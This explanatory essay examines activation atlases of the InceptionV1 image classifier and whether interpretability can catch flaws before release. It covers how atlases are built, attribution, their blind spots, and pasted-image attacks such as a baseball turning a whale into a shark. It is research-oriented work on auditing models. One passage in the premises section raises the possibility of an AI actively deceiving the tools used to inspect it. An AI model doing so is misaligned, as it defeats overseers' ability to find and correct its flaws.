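# Activation atlases as evidence that interpretability can expose exploitable flaws in AI models

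## The 2019 activation atlas and the safety claim made for it

An activation atlas is a mosaic of small computer-generated pictures that maps the visual patterns an image-recognition network has learned to distinguish. Five researchers introduced the technique on 6 March 2019: Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson at Google, and Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah at OpenAI. Using the atlas, they found associations that the network should not have made. The red stitching on a baseball made the network more likely to label an image "great white shark", and when the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the whale a shark. The atlas is an example of interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained model computes by studying its internal workings. OpenAI presented it as a step towards auditing AI systems for safety, reasoning that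 people who understand what happens inside a model can catch its flaws before anyone relies on it.

The full account, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), appeared in Distill, a machine-learning journal that Olah had co-founded and that specializes in interactive articles. Readers could zoom around the atlas. Carter wrote most of the text and ran most of the experiments, Johnson inspired the original idea, and Schubert did the numerical analysis of the pasted pictures. Phillip Isola, who was not one of the five authors, edited the article, and three reviewers commented, two of them anonymously. The team also released code notebooks so that others could build atlases and look for faults. Each company announced the work on the same day, but the two announcements interpret it quite differently.

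### The network and its parts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The one discussed here is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It won the classification task in the 2014 round of an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people had labelled by hand. The contest used a reduced list of 1,000 classes, including everyday things ("frying pan", "snorkel", "carbonara") and some that are hard for most people to tell apart, such as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog.

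InceptionV1 processes a picture in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. A layer consists of neurons, simple units that each compute a single number, which is high when the pattern the neuron responds to is present. One neuron might respond to a dog's ear, and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line. Neurons acquire these roles during training, as an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to fit a large set of labelled photographs. Engineers don't assign them. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues count 22 layers, but the atlas treats each of the network's larger building blocks as one layer, which gives about ten. It labels these blocks from "mixed3a", near the input, to "mixed5b", just before the output.

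The block mixed4c, about halfway through the network, has 512 neurons. The network applies these same neurons at every point of a 14-by-14 grid laid over the image, so one image produces 196 lists of 512 numbers at that layer. Each list is an activation vector, which records how strongly every neuron in the layer fires at one position.

After the last block the network averages over the grid and combines the averages into 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

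$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. It follows that only the differences between logits matter. Suppose "grey whale" leads "great white shark" by 2. The network then gives the whale $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of the shark, and anything that adds more than 2 to the shark's logit while leaving the whale's alone will reverse the order. An intruding object can thus change the label with the whale still in plain view.

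A person can't interpret a list of 512 numbers by reading it, so researchers usually turn to feature visualization. A program starts from a chosen neuron or activation vector and adjusts an image step by step until that image strongly excites the neuron or reproduces something close to the vector. The resulting picture, often a strange one, shows what the numbers stand for. Earlier researchers had made such pictures for single neurons and for the activation vectors of single photographs. Carter and colleagues found both approaches too narrow, because neurons rarely work alone and a single photograph shows only a small part of what the network represents. Their atlas draws on activation vectors from a million ImageNet photographs, laid out so that similar ones sit close together, with one feature visualization for each small region.

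Researchers already knew how to fool networks of this sort. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed barely visible changes to photographs that made a classifier mislabel them. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Theorists were still analysing this weakness in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They used an algorithm to compute a conspicuous sticker, printed it, and put it on a table next to a banana. A classifier that had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence then labelled it "toaster" with 99%. In both methods an algorithm searches for whatever changes the network's output, and the person who runs it need not know why the result works. The baseball,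 by contrast, is an ordinary picture that people chose because they had a theory about the network.

### The argument from auditing

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019), written by Olah and Schubert, raises safety early. They argued that understanding neural networks is more than a matter of scientific curiosity, because "our lack of understanding handicaps our ability to audit neural networks" and to make sure that they are safe where the stakes are high. Before releasing critical software, they noted, developers can review all the paths through the code, or even use formal verification to prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. The means of doing anything similar for neural networks were much more limited. Even InceptionV1, a small network by later standards, depends on nearly seven million learned numbers, and a reviewer cannot read any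 of them as a rule the way they could read a line of code.

Olah and Schubert wrote that with the atlas "humans can discover unanticipated issues in neural networks", and they named two kinds. In the first, a network relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that often appears with a class in the training photographs but does not make an object a member of that class. For example, the network treated noodles as evidence for a wok over a frying pan. In the second, a network uses one internal feature for two different classes, as with the baseball and the shark, which leads to what they called "strange bugs". They found the noodles especially interesting, even though other pasted pictures were often better at fooling the network, because a model that has learned a correlate of the right answer rather than a cause is structurally similar to one that has learned an unfair bias, a kind of error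 they had particular reason to worry about.

Olah went further in an interview for The Verge's *A new tool from Google and OpenAI...* (2019). Engineers can use test data to try to make a system fail, he said, but that approach will always be limited by what they know can go wrong. He described the atlas, for those willing to invest the energy, as "a new tool for surfacing unknown-unknown problems", meaning faults nobody has thought to look for. This is a stronger claim than the general point about auditing. A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on background scenery can collect photographs with unusual backgrounds and measure the effect, but a tester without a hint is very unlikely to think of adding a baseball to a picture of a whale.

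Carter and colleagues made a similar point in the Distill article, writing that the atlas had revealed the possibility of these attacks "before we knew to look for them". Carter also told reporters for VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases* (2019) that the team had not known about such an association until it turned up in the atlas. Olah was more guarded in the VentureBeat article than he had been with The Verge. He said that, to the extent that people worry about how these systems might behave in the real world, being able to understand and audit them "may be" really important.

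Google's announcement, which Carter (2019) published under the same title as the paper, has a different emphasis. Carter introduced the atlas as a way of finding out what image classifiers respond to, and likened it to "a machine-learned alphabet for images", a stock of simple visual concepts that the network combines into complex ones. Most of the post describes examples, including leaves, water, buildings, and the many scales and angles at which the network detects a tile roof. Carter mentioned the baseball as a hint of "a shortcut taken by this research model" and reported the test on the whale. Carter noted at the start that such networks already help to drive cars, but the post makes no argument about audits or safety. It ends with the hope that atlases will make machine learning more accessible and interpretable.

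The Distill article also covers aims other than finding exploitable mistakes. The authors expected that a better understanding of hidden layers would build confidence in models and reveal where a model "isn't doing what we want". They also spent much of their conclusion on new tools for working with images, such as a paint program whose palette holds concepts like "tree" instead of colours, or a way to search a large collection of photographs for visual qualities that are hard to put into words. Carter's remarks to The Verge also went beyond mistakes. He was struck that the network, in telling scuba divers from snorkellers, had linked turtles with the divers and birds with the snorkellers. Turtles occur in deeper water and birds at the surface, but nobody had directed the network to learn that, and Carter called it "sort of like a deeper understanding of the world".

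The Verge's reporter considered the activation atlas a step forward in feature visualization but not necessarily a huge breakthrough. Ramprasaath Selvaraju, a PhD student at Georgia Tech who was not involved in the project, called the tool "incredibly useful" for the way it combined existing ideas. He said interpretability would become necessary once networks routinely steered cars and guided robots. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for readers concerned with AI safety, listed the paper first among its highlights.

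The clearest statement of this work's goal came later in 2019, when the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarized a series of conversations with Olah in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human abilities. Hubinger noted that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah had listed four ways interpretability might make such systems safer, and he ranked catching problems through audits as the most important, ahead of designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Hubinger compared an audit before release to a mulligan, a golfer's second try at a bad shot, because developers can inspect what a model has learned and, if they dislike what they find, discard it and train another.

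### Four premises

In March 2019, five people studied pictures of a network's internal activity, noticed some that looked out of place, and used them to fool the network. Concluding from this that interpretability catches flaws in AI systems before release requires four premises.

Premise A is that the researchers read the atlas correctly. An atlas consists of pictures that a person has to interpret. Someone thinks that one of the pictures supporting "great white shark" resembles the stitching on a baseball, and concludes that a single detector inside the network responds both to stitching and to a shark's open mouth. Pasting the baseball into the whale photograph tests that reading, but the result supports it only if the patch worked for the reason the researchers gave. The patch might have changed the classifier's answer for another reason, such as covering part of the whale.

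Premise B is that the researchers had to look inside the model to find its flaws. The alternative is outside testing, which looks for flaws using only inputs, outputs and training data. Olah's remark about unknown unknowns rests on Premise B. If the premise is false, the flaws are still real and the reading of the atlas may still be sound, but interpretability loses the credit, because someone could have found the same flaws by testing the model on photographs of woks.

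Premise C is that the method finds flaws reliably. A tool that misses nine flaws out of ten could still make a few striking discoveries, and an auditor who is about to approve a system needs to know about the misses. OpenAI's comparison sets a high standard, since the software reviewer in it goes through all the paths, not only the ones that catch the eye. Olah's team seems to have accepted that standard. As Hubinger described their aim, interpretability techniques should not have to "get lucky" to find a problem.

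Premise D has two parts. First, people must be able to act on what they find before release, by repairing the model or discarding it. InceptionV1 was a five-year-old research model by 2019, so its investigators had no release to hold back and no deadline to meet. Second, the result must carry over to the systems and flaws that safety researchers worry about. InceptionV1 chooses among 1,000 labels, whereas the systems at the centre of AI safety research hold conversations, write software and act on instructions over many steps. The flaws differ too, since a classifier that confuses stitching with teeth is making a mistake about appearances and does nothing to hide it from investigators. Hubinger therefore said the second try could help a good deal with ordinary failures, as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools people use to inspect it.

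## How an activation atlas is built

Carter and colleagues wanted a readable overview of what one layer of InceptionV1 can represent. They mapped combinations of neurons, because neurons rarely work alone. A feature visualization of every neuron would have meant 512 pictures for the layer mixed4c. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet. Letters can spell any English word, but a list of words shows far more about what people say in English than a list of letters does.

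Even if each of the 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about $10^{154}$ possible patterns, most of which photographs would never produce. The atlas therefore includes only patterns that real photographs produce. Andrej Karpathy made a related kind of map in 2014. He arranged photographs by the activations they caused, so that pictures with similar effects on the network sat side by side, but viewers still had to guess what neighbouring pictures had in common. Carter's team kept the arrangement and replaced the photographs with feature visualizations.

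### From a million photographs to a grid

The procedure starts with one million random photographs from the ImageNet training set. A program runs each one through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges of the image because of boundary effects. Keeping every position at mixed4c would have produced 196 times as many vectors. The team found that even 100,000 vectors were often enough.

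Each vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which an algorithm called UMAP then flattens onto a plane. UMAP links each vector to the ones most similar to it, then arranges the points so that linked ones end up close together and the rest spread apart. *Simple Activation Atlas*, the code notebook that reproduces the method, links each vector to 20 neighbours and measures similarity by the angle between vectors, ignoring their length. A faint dog's ear and a vivid one can therefore land in the same place. UMAP preserves some of the local structure of the original space, so nearby points usually resemble each other.

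A million dots are hard to read, so the program lays a grid over the plane and averages the vectors whose dots fall in each cell. Each average becomes one small picture, or icon, which can be scaled to show how many vectors it represents. The interactive explorer at Distill offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320 cells.

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads are at the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. People and printed text are on the opposite side. These regions are vaguer in earlier layers. Mixed4a has only a blurry "mammalian" area, which has separated into animals and people by mixed4b. Later layers also combine concepts. Sand and water are distinct at mixed4c, but a single activation seems to represent both at mixed5b.

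### Turning an average into a picture

To draw the icon for a cell, the program runs feature visualization on the cell's average vector, $v$. At each step it checks the activation vector $h$ that the current image causes at the centre of the layer's grid. The usual measure of success is the dot product $h \cdot v$, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. An image can raise the dot product by pointing $h$ in the right direction, but also just by making $h$ large. The authors wanted direction to matter more, so they multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

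$$(h \cdot v)\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{n} = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$. The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the average vector is $v = (3, 4)$. One candidate image gives $h = (4, 3)$ and another gives $h = (0, 10)$. The first is closer to $v$ in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 against 0.8, but its dot product with $v$ is only 24, against 40 for the second. With $n = 4$, the value in the notebook, the scores are $24 \times 0.96^4 \approx 20.4$ and $40 \times 0.8^4 \approx 16.4$, so the first image scores higher. With $n = 2$, the scores would be about 22.1 and 25.6, and the second image would score higher.

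The program also "whitens" the activations to correct for some neurons firing strongly for almost everything and many rising and falling together. The researchers found that whitening can improve the pictures but said they did not fully understand why. At each step the program shifts, rescales and rotates the image a little, so that the result can't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. An icon that looks like red stitching is therefore one of many images that would excite the same neurons, and its appearance depends on these settings as well as on the network. This is a reasonable starting point for anyone who doubts that the researchers read the atlas correctly (Premise A).

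### Estimating which class an activation supports

An icon shows roughly what a group of vectors stands for, but not which labels those vectors favour. For that the atlas uses attribution, in a form that the team took from Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The attribution of an activation vector $h$ to a class $c$ is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \text{logit}_c$$

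The gradient $\nabla_h \text{logit}_c$ has one number per neuron, the rate at which the logit of class $c$ changes as that neuron's activation increases. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the products.

With two neurons again and $h = (2, 1)$, rates of $(0.6, -0.4)$ for "great white shark" give the shark an attribution of $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Rates of $(0.1, 0.3)$ for "grey whale" give the whale an attribution of $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. This vector supports both labels and favours the shark by 0.3. The program repeats the calculation for all 1,000 classes and every sampled vector, averages the results within each cell, and labels the cell with the highest-scoring class.

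At mixed5b, the last layer before the output, the formula is exact. The only operations left after that layer are an average over its 7-by-7 grid of positions and a weighted sum for each class:

$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} w_c \cdot h_{x,y}$$

The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ are fixed after training, so the gradient with respect to the vector at any one position is $w_c/49$ for every photograph. Multiplying this gradient by $h$ gives exactly that position's term in the sum, and setting the vector to zero would lower the logit by that amount.

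Earlier in the network this no longer holds. The blocks between mixed4c and the logits contain many neurons that output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold, and pooling steps that pass on only the largest value in a neighbourhood. The rate at which a neuron affects a logit therefore depends on the activations of the others. The formula is a linear approximation because it applies the rate at the current point all the way down to zero activation.

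Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron's activation $a$ adds $2 \times \max(0, a - 3)$ to a logit, so that it has no effect until it passes 3. At $a = 4$ it adds 2, but the gradient is 2, so the attribution, gradient times activation, is 8. At $a = 2$ the gradient and the attribution are both zero, yet the logit would rise by 2 if something else in the picture raised $a$ to 4. The second error is worse for an auditor, because a feature that affects the output only in combination with others can have zero attribution in every photograph where it appears alone.

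The authors acknowledged these weaknesses. They reported that in early layers the average attribution is tiny and the top class for a cell is fairly arbitrary, because a texture means little without its surroundings. They also replaced the true gradient through the pooling steps, which was noisy, with a smoother one. Olah and colleagues had gone further the year before, writing that no attribution method seemed clearly right and that there was reason to think none of the existing ones was quite right.

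### Atlases of one class, and of two

The full atlas is overwhelming for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes a particular class. One remedy is to fade each icon in proportion to how little it supports that class. For "fireboat" at layer mixed4d, this leaves groups of icons showing windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the two classes differ at that layer mainly because water supports "fireboat" and buildings support "streetcar".

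A class activation atlas keeps only the vectors associated with one class and lays them out again. The researchers preferred t-SNE, an older algorithm with the same purpose as UMAP, for this layout and suspected that it worked better because the data were sparser. The example atlases in Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* show features of both the animal and its habitat. The one for "red fox" has pointy ears, white snouts, woods and snow, and the one for "ibex" has horns and rocky hillsides.

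The rule for deciding which vectors belong to a class affects which flaws can show up. The simplest rule keeps a vector only if it supports that class more than any other. This removes the fish from the atlas for "snorkel", because a fish-like activation mainly supports some kind of fish, even though it also raises the score for "snorkel" considerably. When Carter and colleagues compared classes, they instead used what they call magnitude filtering, which keeps every vector with a large attribution to the class, whatever else it supports. The simpler rule would probably have removed both the icon that looked like a baseball, which supported "baseball" more than any other class, and the noodle icon, which had a strong attribution to "carbonara".

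The comparison plot puts two classes on one chart. An icon's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes. t-SNE sets the vertical position, which serves only to group similar icons. In the invented example, the vector with attributions of 0.8 to the shark and 0.5 to the whale would sit 0.3 towards the shark's side. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the horizontal axis measures what decides between the two labels. Where attribution is exact, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the ratio of the shark's probability to the whale's by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

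On this plot, the team noticed the stitching, the noodles and a shiny metal object among the icons for scuba divers. The procedure does not mark any icon as a mistake. The stitching stood out to the team because they know what sharks look like, and they would have overlooked an association that seemed plausible to them. They also had to choose which two of the thousand classes to compare, out of 499,500 possible pairs, and they note that not every comparison reveals something exploitable.

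### What the method can hide

Carter and colleagues end their article with a list of limitations for people who might build atlases. The list doesn't cover audits, but each limitation can cause an audit to miss a particular kind of flaw.

An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled data. The authors sampled from the training photographs to see what the model had learned to recognize. Responses that arise only from inputs unlike those photographs, such as a sticker computed by an algorithm or the output of an unfamiliar kind of camera, do not appear in the atlas. Rare responses can also be missing. A pattern that occurs in one sample out of 200,000 would appear about five times among a million vectors, and the notebook leaves a cell blank unless it holds more than ten.

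Averaging can hide unusual activations that the sampling caught. If a cell holds 95 vectors for open water and 5 for something odd, the odd ones make up only 5% of the average, and the icon will almost certainly look like water. *Activation Atlas* warns that the wrong grid size can hide important features in this way. A finer grid helps only up to a point, because a million vectors spread over the 102,400 cells of a 320 by 320 grid average fewer than ten per cell. The notebook also moves the most outlying points in to the border of the map, where they share cells with whatever else is there. Olah and colleagues described the underlying tradeoff in 2018. Showing every detector would require "hours of human auditing" to review the many that matter slightly, but any way of grouping them loses information.

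UMAP and t-SNE can lay out the same vectors differently, and so can one algorithm run with different parameters. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to chart how a small language model handles different kinds of text. They noted that UMAP does not preserve the global structure of the data and draws the data as roughly evenly dense even when they are not. They therefore relied only on large-scale patterns, and checked that these recurred in four separately trained copies of the model. A single atlas offers no such check. Its layout might spread the vectors behind a flaw over several cells, too thinly to stand out in any of them. It might also create a false alarm by putting unrelated vectors in one cell, which would produce a blended icon that matches nothing in the network.

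Carter's team tried clustering algorithms, which group vectors by closeness in the original space and so avoid that second problem. They decided against them because the images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and because a flat layout lets readers zoom. Those are good reasons if the atlas is meant for exploring, but an auditor might accept worse images to get more faithful groups.

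The atlas also loses information about combinations of features, although it was designed to show them. It displays whole vectors as they occurred, not how the network could mix their parts in new ways. It keeps only one position per photograph, so it doesn't record what else appeared in the image. A flaw that arises only when two features occur together can stay hidden even if each feature has its own icon. In the example of the whale and the baseball, the plot showed the stitching, and people thought of putting a ball next to a whale. Errors are also hard to trace from layer to layer, because similar features land in unrelated places in each layer's atlas.

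The last limitation is that atlases are hard to compare across models. Given atlases of two slightly different models, the authors write, "it's hard to take away anything." A developer who retrains a network to remove a flaw cannot overlay the new atlas on the old one to see whether the flaw is gone or retraining has introduced another, and has to interpret each atlas separately.

### Later maps

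Since 2023 researchers have drawn similar maps of language models. Most plot features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Anthropic extracted millions of such features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet in 2024 and called the result a "rough conceptual map". That December the interpretability company Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, with an interactive UMAP chart, and cautioned that its features captured only a fraction of the model's computation. These maps share some of the activation atlas's blind spots. According to *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), UMAP charts of these features often suffer from overplotting and misleading neighbourhoods. The paper focuses instead on concepts that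 people have picked in advance, which makes it much less likely to find a problem nobody thought to look for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a zoomable map with several levels of detail, on which rare features stand apart, and tested it on 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. However, they positioned each feature by a short description that another language model had written of it, so their map shows which descriptions are alike. To compare models, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on several models at once and then fitted each new model to it, so that all of them share the same coordinates. The shared dictionary left 59% of the variance in one new model's activations unexplained, and 73% in another's. Wu and Che trained a second dictionary on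 this remainder and searched it for anything specific to the new model, including flaws that they had planted there themselves.

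## The two kinds of flaw the atlas revealed

Carter and colleagues found their three best-known flaws by plotting comparisons between classes that people might also confuse: snorkels with scuba divers, grey whales with great white sharks, and frying pans with woks. Most of the icons made sense, but one on each plot looked out of place. The team tested what it might mean by pasting a small picture into a photograph.

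### From odd icon to altered photograph

On the snorkel side of the first plot, Carter and colleagues saw bird-like creatures and clear tubes. On the scuba side they saw shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. The activation vectors behind the metallic icon strongly supported a third class, "steam locomotive", which has no obvious connection with diving. Carter told The Verge that the team then tested whether adding a locomotive would make the network mistake a snorkeller for a scuba diver. When they pasted one into an ImageNet photograph labelled "snorkel", the network's answer changed to "scuba diver". The explanation, which came later, is that a locomotive's smooth, curved metal resembles a diver's air tank, so the network seems to use one detector for both. Snorkellers don't carry tanks, so the detector helps tell the two classes apart. VentureBeat reported the test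 the wrong way round, with the locomotive pasted into a picture of a scuba diver. That version would have shown very little, because the picture would already have had the label the team was trying to produce.

The second plot compared the grey whale with the great white shark. The shark icons included water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. WIRED's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) suggested that a person squinting at it might see either rows of white teeth and gums or the seams of a ball. The team concluded that one detector was responding both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. They found the same detector in the shark's atlas at mixed5b, where it supported many ball classes, "baseball" most strongly. Attribution is exact at that layer, so the linear approximation can't have created the detector's double role.

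The test photograph showed a grey whale's fin cutting through rough water. WIRED's reporter would not have tried to guess which animal it belonged to. With a small baseball pasted in, the network's top answer was "great white shark", and with a larger one it was "baseball".

The starting scores can explain why the network answers "great white shark" before "baseball" as the ball grows, even though the ball supports "baseball" more strongly at any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unaltered photograph gives the whale a logit of 10, the shark 9 and the baseball 2, and that each increase in the ball's size adds 1 to the shark's logit and 3 to the baseball's without changing the whale's. After two increases the shark has 11, the whale 10 and the baseball 8, so the network answers "great white shark". After four, the shark has 13 and the baseball 14, so it answers "baseball". The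 shark overtakes the whale first because the fin and the water had already brought its score close to the whale's. If this is right, the trick should work best on photographs that already have a fairly high shark score, and adding a baseball to a picture of a kitchen should almost never produce "great white shark".

The third plot mostly showed sensible differences between the pans, with frying pans more squarish and woks rounder and deeper. But something resembling noodles also appeared on the wok side, and its vectors strongly supported "carbonara". When the team added noodles to a photograph labelled "frying pan", the score for "frying pan" fell less than the original label's score had fallen in the other two trials. They had some reason to expect this smaller drop, because the noodle icons sat nearer the middle of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller. They suspected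 that the model linked noodles with woks because the training set contained more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles.

### What separates the two kinds

The noodle case is a spurious correlation. As far as anyone knows, the detector responds only to noodles, so it detects them correctly. The flaw is that the network counts them as evidence of a wok. Noodles don't make a pan a wok, but the network learned this association because they apparently appeared more often with woks in the training photographs.

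The baseball and the locomotive are examples of what the team called multi-use features, where a single detector responds to two different things that look alike. One of them belongs to the class, as teeth belong to a shark. The other, such as the baseball, counts as evidence only because it triggers the same detector, and it need not appear in any photograph of the class.

The two kinds of flaw look the same on the plot. Each of the three icons strongly supports a class outside the comparison ("steam locomotive", "baseball", "carbonara") and also favours one of the two classes being compared. To tell which kind of flaw an icon represents, a person has to know or assume something about the training photographs. The baseball is easy to classify because few people would expect balls in pictures of sharks.

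The locomotive example is harder to classify. It counts as a multi-use feature if the detector is responding to divers' air tanks, which is plausible but still a guess. Divers also visit shipwrecks, and if many of ImageNet's scuba photographs showed old boilers on the seabed, the flaw would be a spurious correlation. The same icon would still appear in the same place, and a pasted locomotive would have the same effect. Someone could settle the question by covering the air tanks in photographs of divers and checking whether the detector's response fell.

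### Would different training photographs remove the flaws?

For the noodles, a different mix of photographs should work, at least in principle. Suppose that noodles appear in 20% of the wok photographs and 4% of the frying-pan photographs (again, invented figures). Seeing noodles then makes a wok five times as likely relative to a frying pan as it was before. A classifier that treats the noodles as evidence independent of the pan's shape should add

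$$\ln\frac{P(\text{noodles}\mid\text{wok})}{P(\text{noodles}\mid\text{frying pan})} = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.04} \approx 1.6$$

to the difference between the two logits. If the developers collect more photographs until noodles are equally common with both pans, the ratio becomes 1 and its logarithm 0, and training no longer rewards the network for preferring woks when it sees noodles. Noodles would still count in favour of both pans over, say, "streetcar", which seems harmless.

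The calculation also shows that noodles were good evidence of a wok in the training photographs, and they would improve the network's accuracy on new photographs with the same mix. They mislead it only where the mix differs. The link between turtles and scuba divers that impressed Carter is also a spurious correlation by the definition above, since a turtle does not make a swimmer a scuba diver. But that link should hold outside the training set, because turtles live in deep water everywhere, whereas what people cook in which pan varies from one kitchen to the next. Rebalancing the training set to remove every such link would deprive the network of a lot of useful context, such as the water that helps it tell a fireboat from a streetcar.

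Rebalancing the training data would not stop the network from mistaking a baseball's stitching for a shark's teeth. The shark photographs presumably contain no baseballs to remove, and if the developers took baseballs out of ImageNet altogether, the network would still have a detector for teeth and gums that a ball might set off. They could instead add unusual photographs of baseballs next to whales, labelled "grey whale", so that the network loses accuracy unless it learns to tell stitching from teeth. But they would have to know about the confusion first, and any other lookalike would need its own set of photographs.

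### Is the shark detector mistaken?

The network's use of one detector for both baseball stitching and a shark's open mouth is not obviously an error, though Google's announcement described the baseball as evidence that the network conflates the two. Training rewarded the network for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and a detector for red marks on a pale curved surface helped with at least two of them. Sharks and baseballs appear in such different surroundings that sharing the detector probably didn't reduce accuracy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a neuron that fires for several concepts is "not necessarily a training failure" and may be an efficient way to use a limited number of dimensions.

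The network's use of the detector's output is easier to criticize. A person who mistook the stitching for teeth would notice that the "mouth" was round, floating in a corner and not attached to a shark. Once they recognized a ball, they would stop counting the stitching as evidence of a shark. Statisticians call this explaining away. The final stage of InceptionV1 has no direct means of doing it, because it only averages over positions and adds up weighted scores. The same vector raises the logits of both "baseball" and "great white shark", and a high score for one does not cancel the support for the other. The network could have learned to compensate, for instance by giving a ball's other visible properties a negative weight for "great white shark", but only from training photographs in which a ball and a shark were rival answers.

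The shared detector is a sensible, efficient way to label photographs like ImageNet's, but anyone who relies on the network to recognize sharks would call it a mistake. A high score on ordinary test photographs would not alert them to it.

### Why networks share features

One possible reason for shared detectors is that a layer needs to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with others, an arrangement called superposition. Most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps seldom matter. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition would explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, like one in the image classifier ResNet50 that fires for both lipstick and wild boars, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical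 Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Stitching and teeth look alike, however, so the atlas's cases may have occurred simply because nothing in training forced the network to separate them. The explanation is unsettled even for unrelated concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that neurons with several meanings also arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

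Superposition might also explain why tiny computed changes can fool a network, since an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once and their small effects add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks that stored more features tended to be more vulnerable, and training them on attacks reduced the number of features. In the full-sized classifier ResNet18, they could estimate superposition only indirectly and could not alter it, so they concluded that it was at least one cause. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave a small network as many dimensions as classes, and all 1,000 of their attacks failed. They call superposition sufficient for the weakness but not necessary.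 They also found that features which often occur together overlap less, which suggests that adding photographs of baseballs beside sharks might help a network separate the two. Unlike Gorton and Lewis, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training on attacks increased both robustness and the number of features in wide networks with easy tasks. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests why the number fell in Gorton and Lewis's networks. In a toy model, training on attacks discarded exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had made fragile, so lower superposition may be partly a by-product of losing them. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. These experiments apply to the shark only by analogy, because none used a pasted object and a baseball works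 through one strong response rather than many small ones.

### Exploitable flaws and harmful ones

The flaw that is easiest to exploit may not do the most damage. According to OpenAI, noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, while some patches aimed at multi-use features succeeded up to 93% of the time, so an attacker would prefer to target those features. But hardly anyone photographs whales and baseballs together, so the link between them should almost never cause an error in ordinary use. People do photograph noodles in frying pans, and the network may mislabel those pictures even without an attacker.

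Olah told WIRED that saboteurs were unlikely to use the method, because they have easier and subtler ones, including patches generated by algorithms. The pasted pictures are therefore mainly useful as evidence about the network. But some features with several uses could still cause harm. The locomotive's detector might respond to the polished steel fittings of a boat, and snorkellers spend time around boats. How much harm a shared detector does depends on how often the lookalike appears next to the wrong class. The atlas doesn't show this, because it records only one position per photograph.

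OpenAI compared the noodles to unfair bias, and the comparison holds for one important type of bias. A program that ranks job applicants might learn to favour certain postcodes because previous successful applicants lived there. Like the noodles, the postcode goes with the right answer in the training data but does nothing to make it right. Olah drew the same parallel for VentureBeat, and said that a technique like the atlas could show when such a feature was important to a model's decisions.

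Bias is harder to audit than the association between noodles and woks. Nobody disputes which pans are woks, but in the hiring example the labels may record the prejudices of earlier managers. A model could then be unfair while predicting its labels perfectly and for the "right" reasons. An auditor who compares the model's associations with what really determines the label would find nothing wrong.

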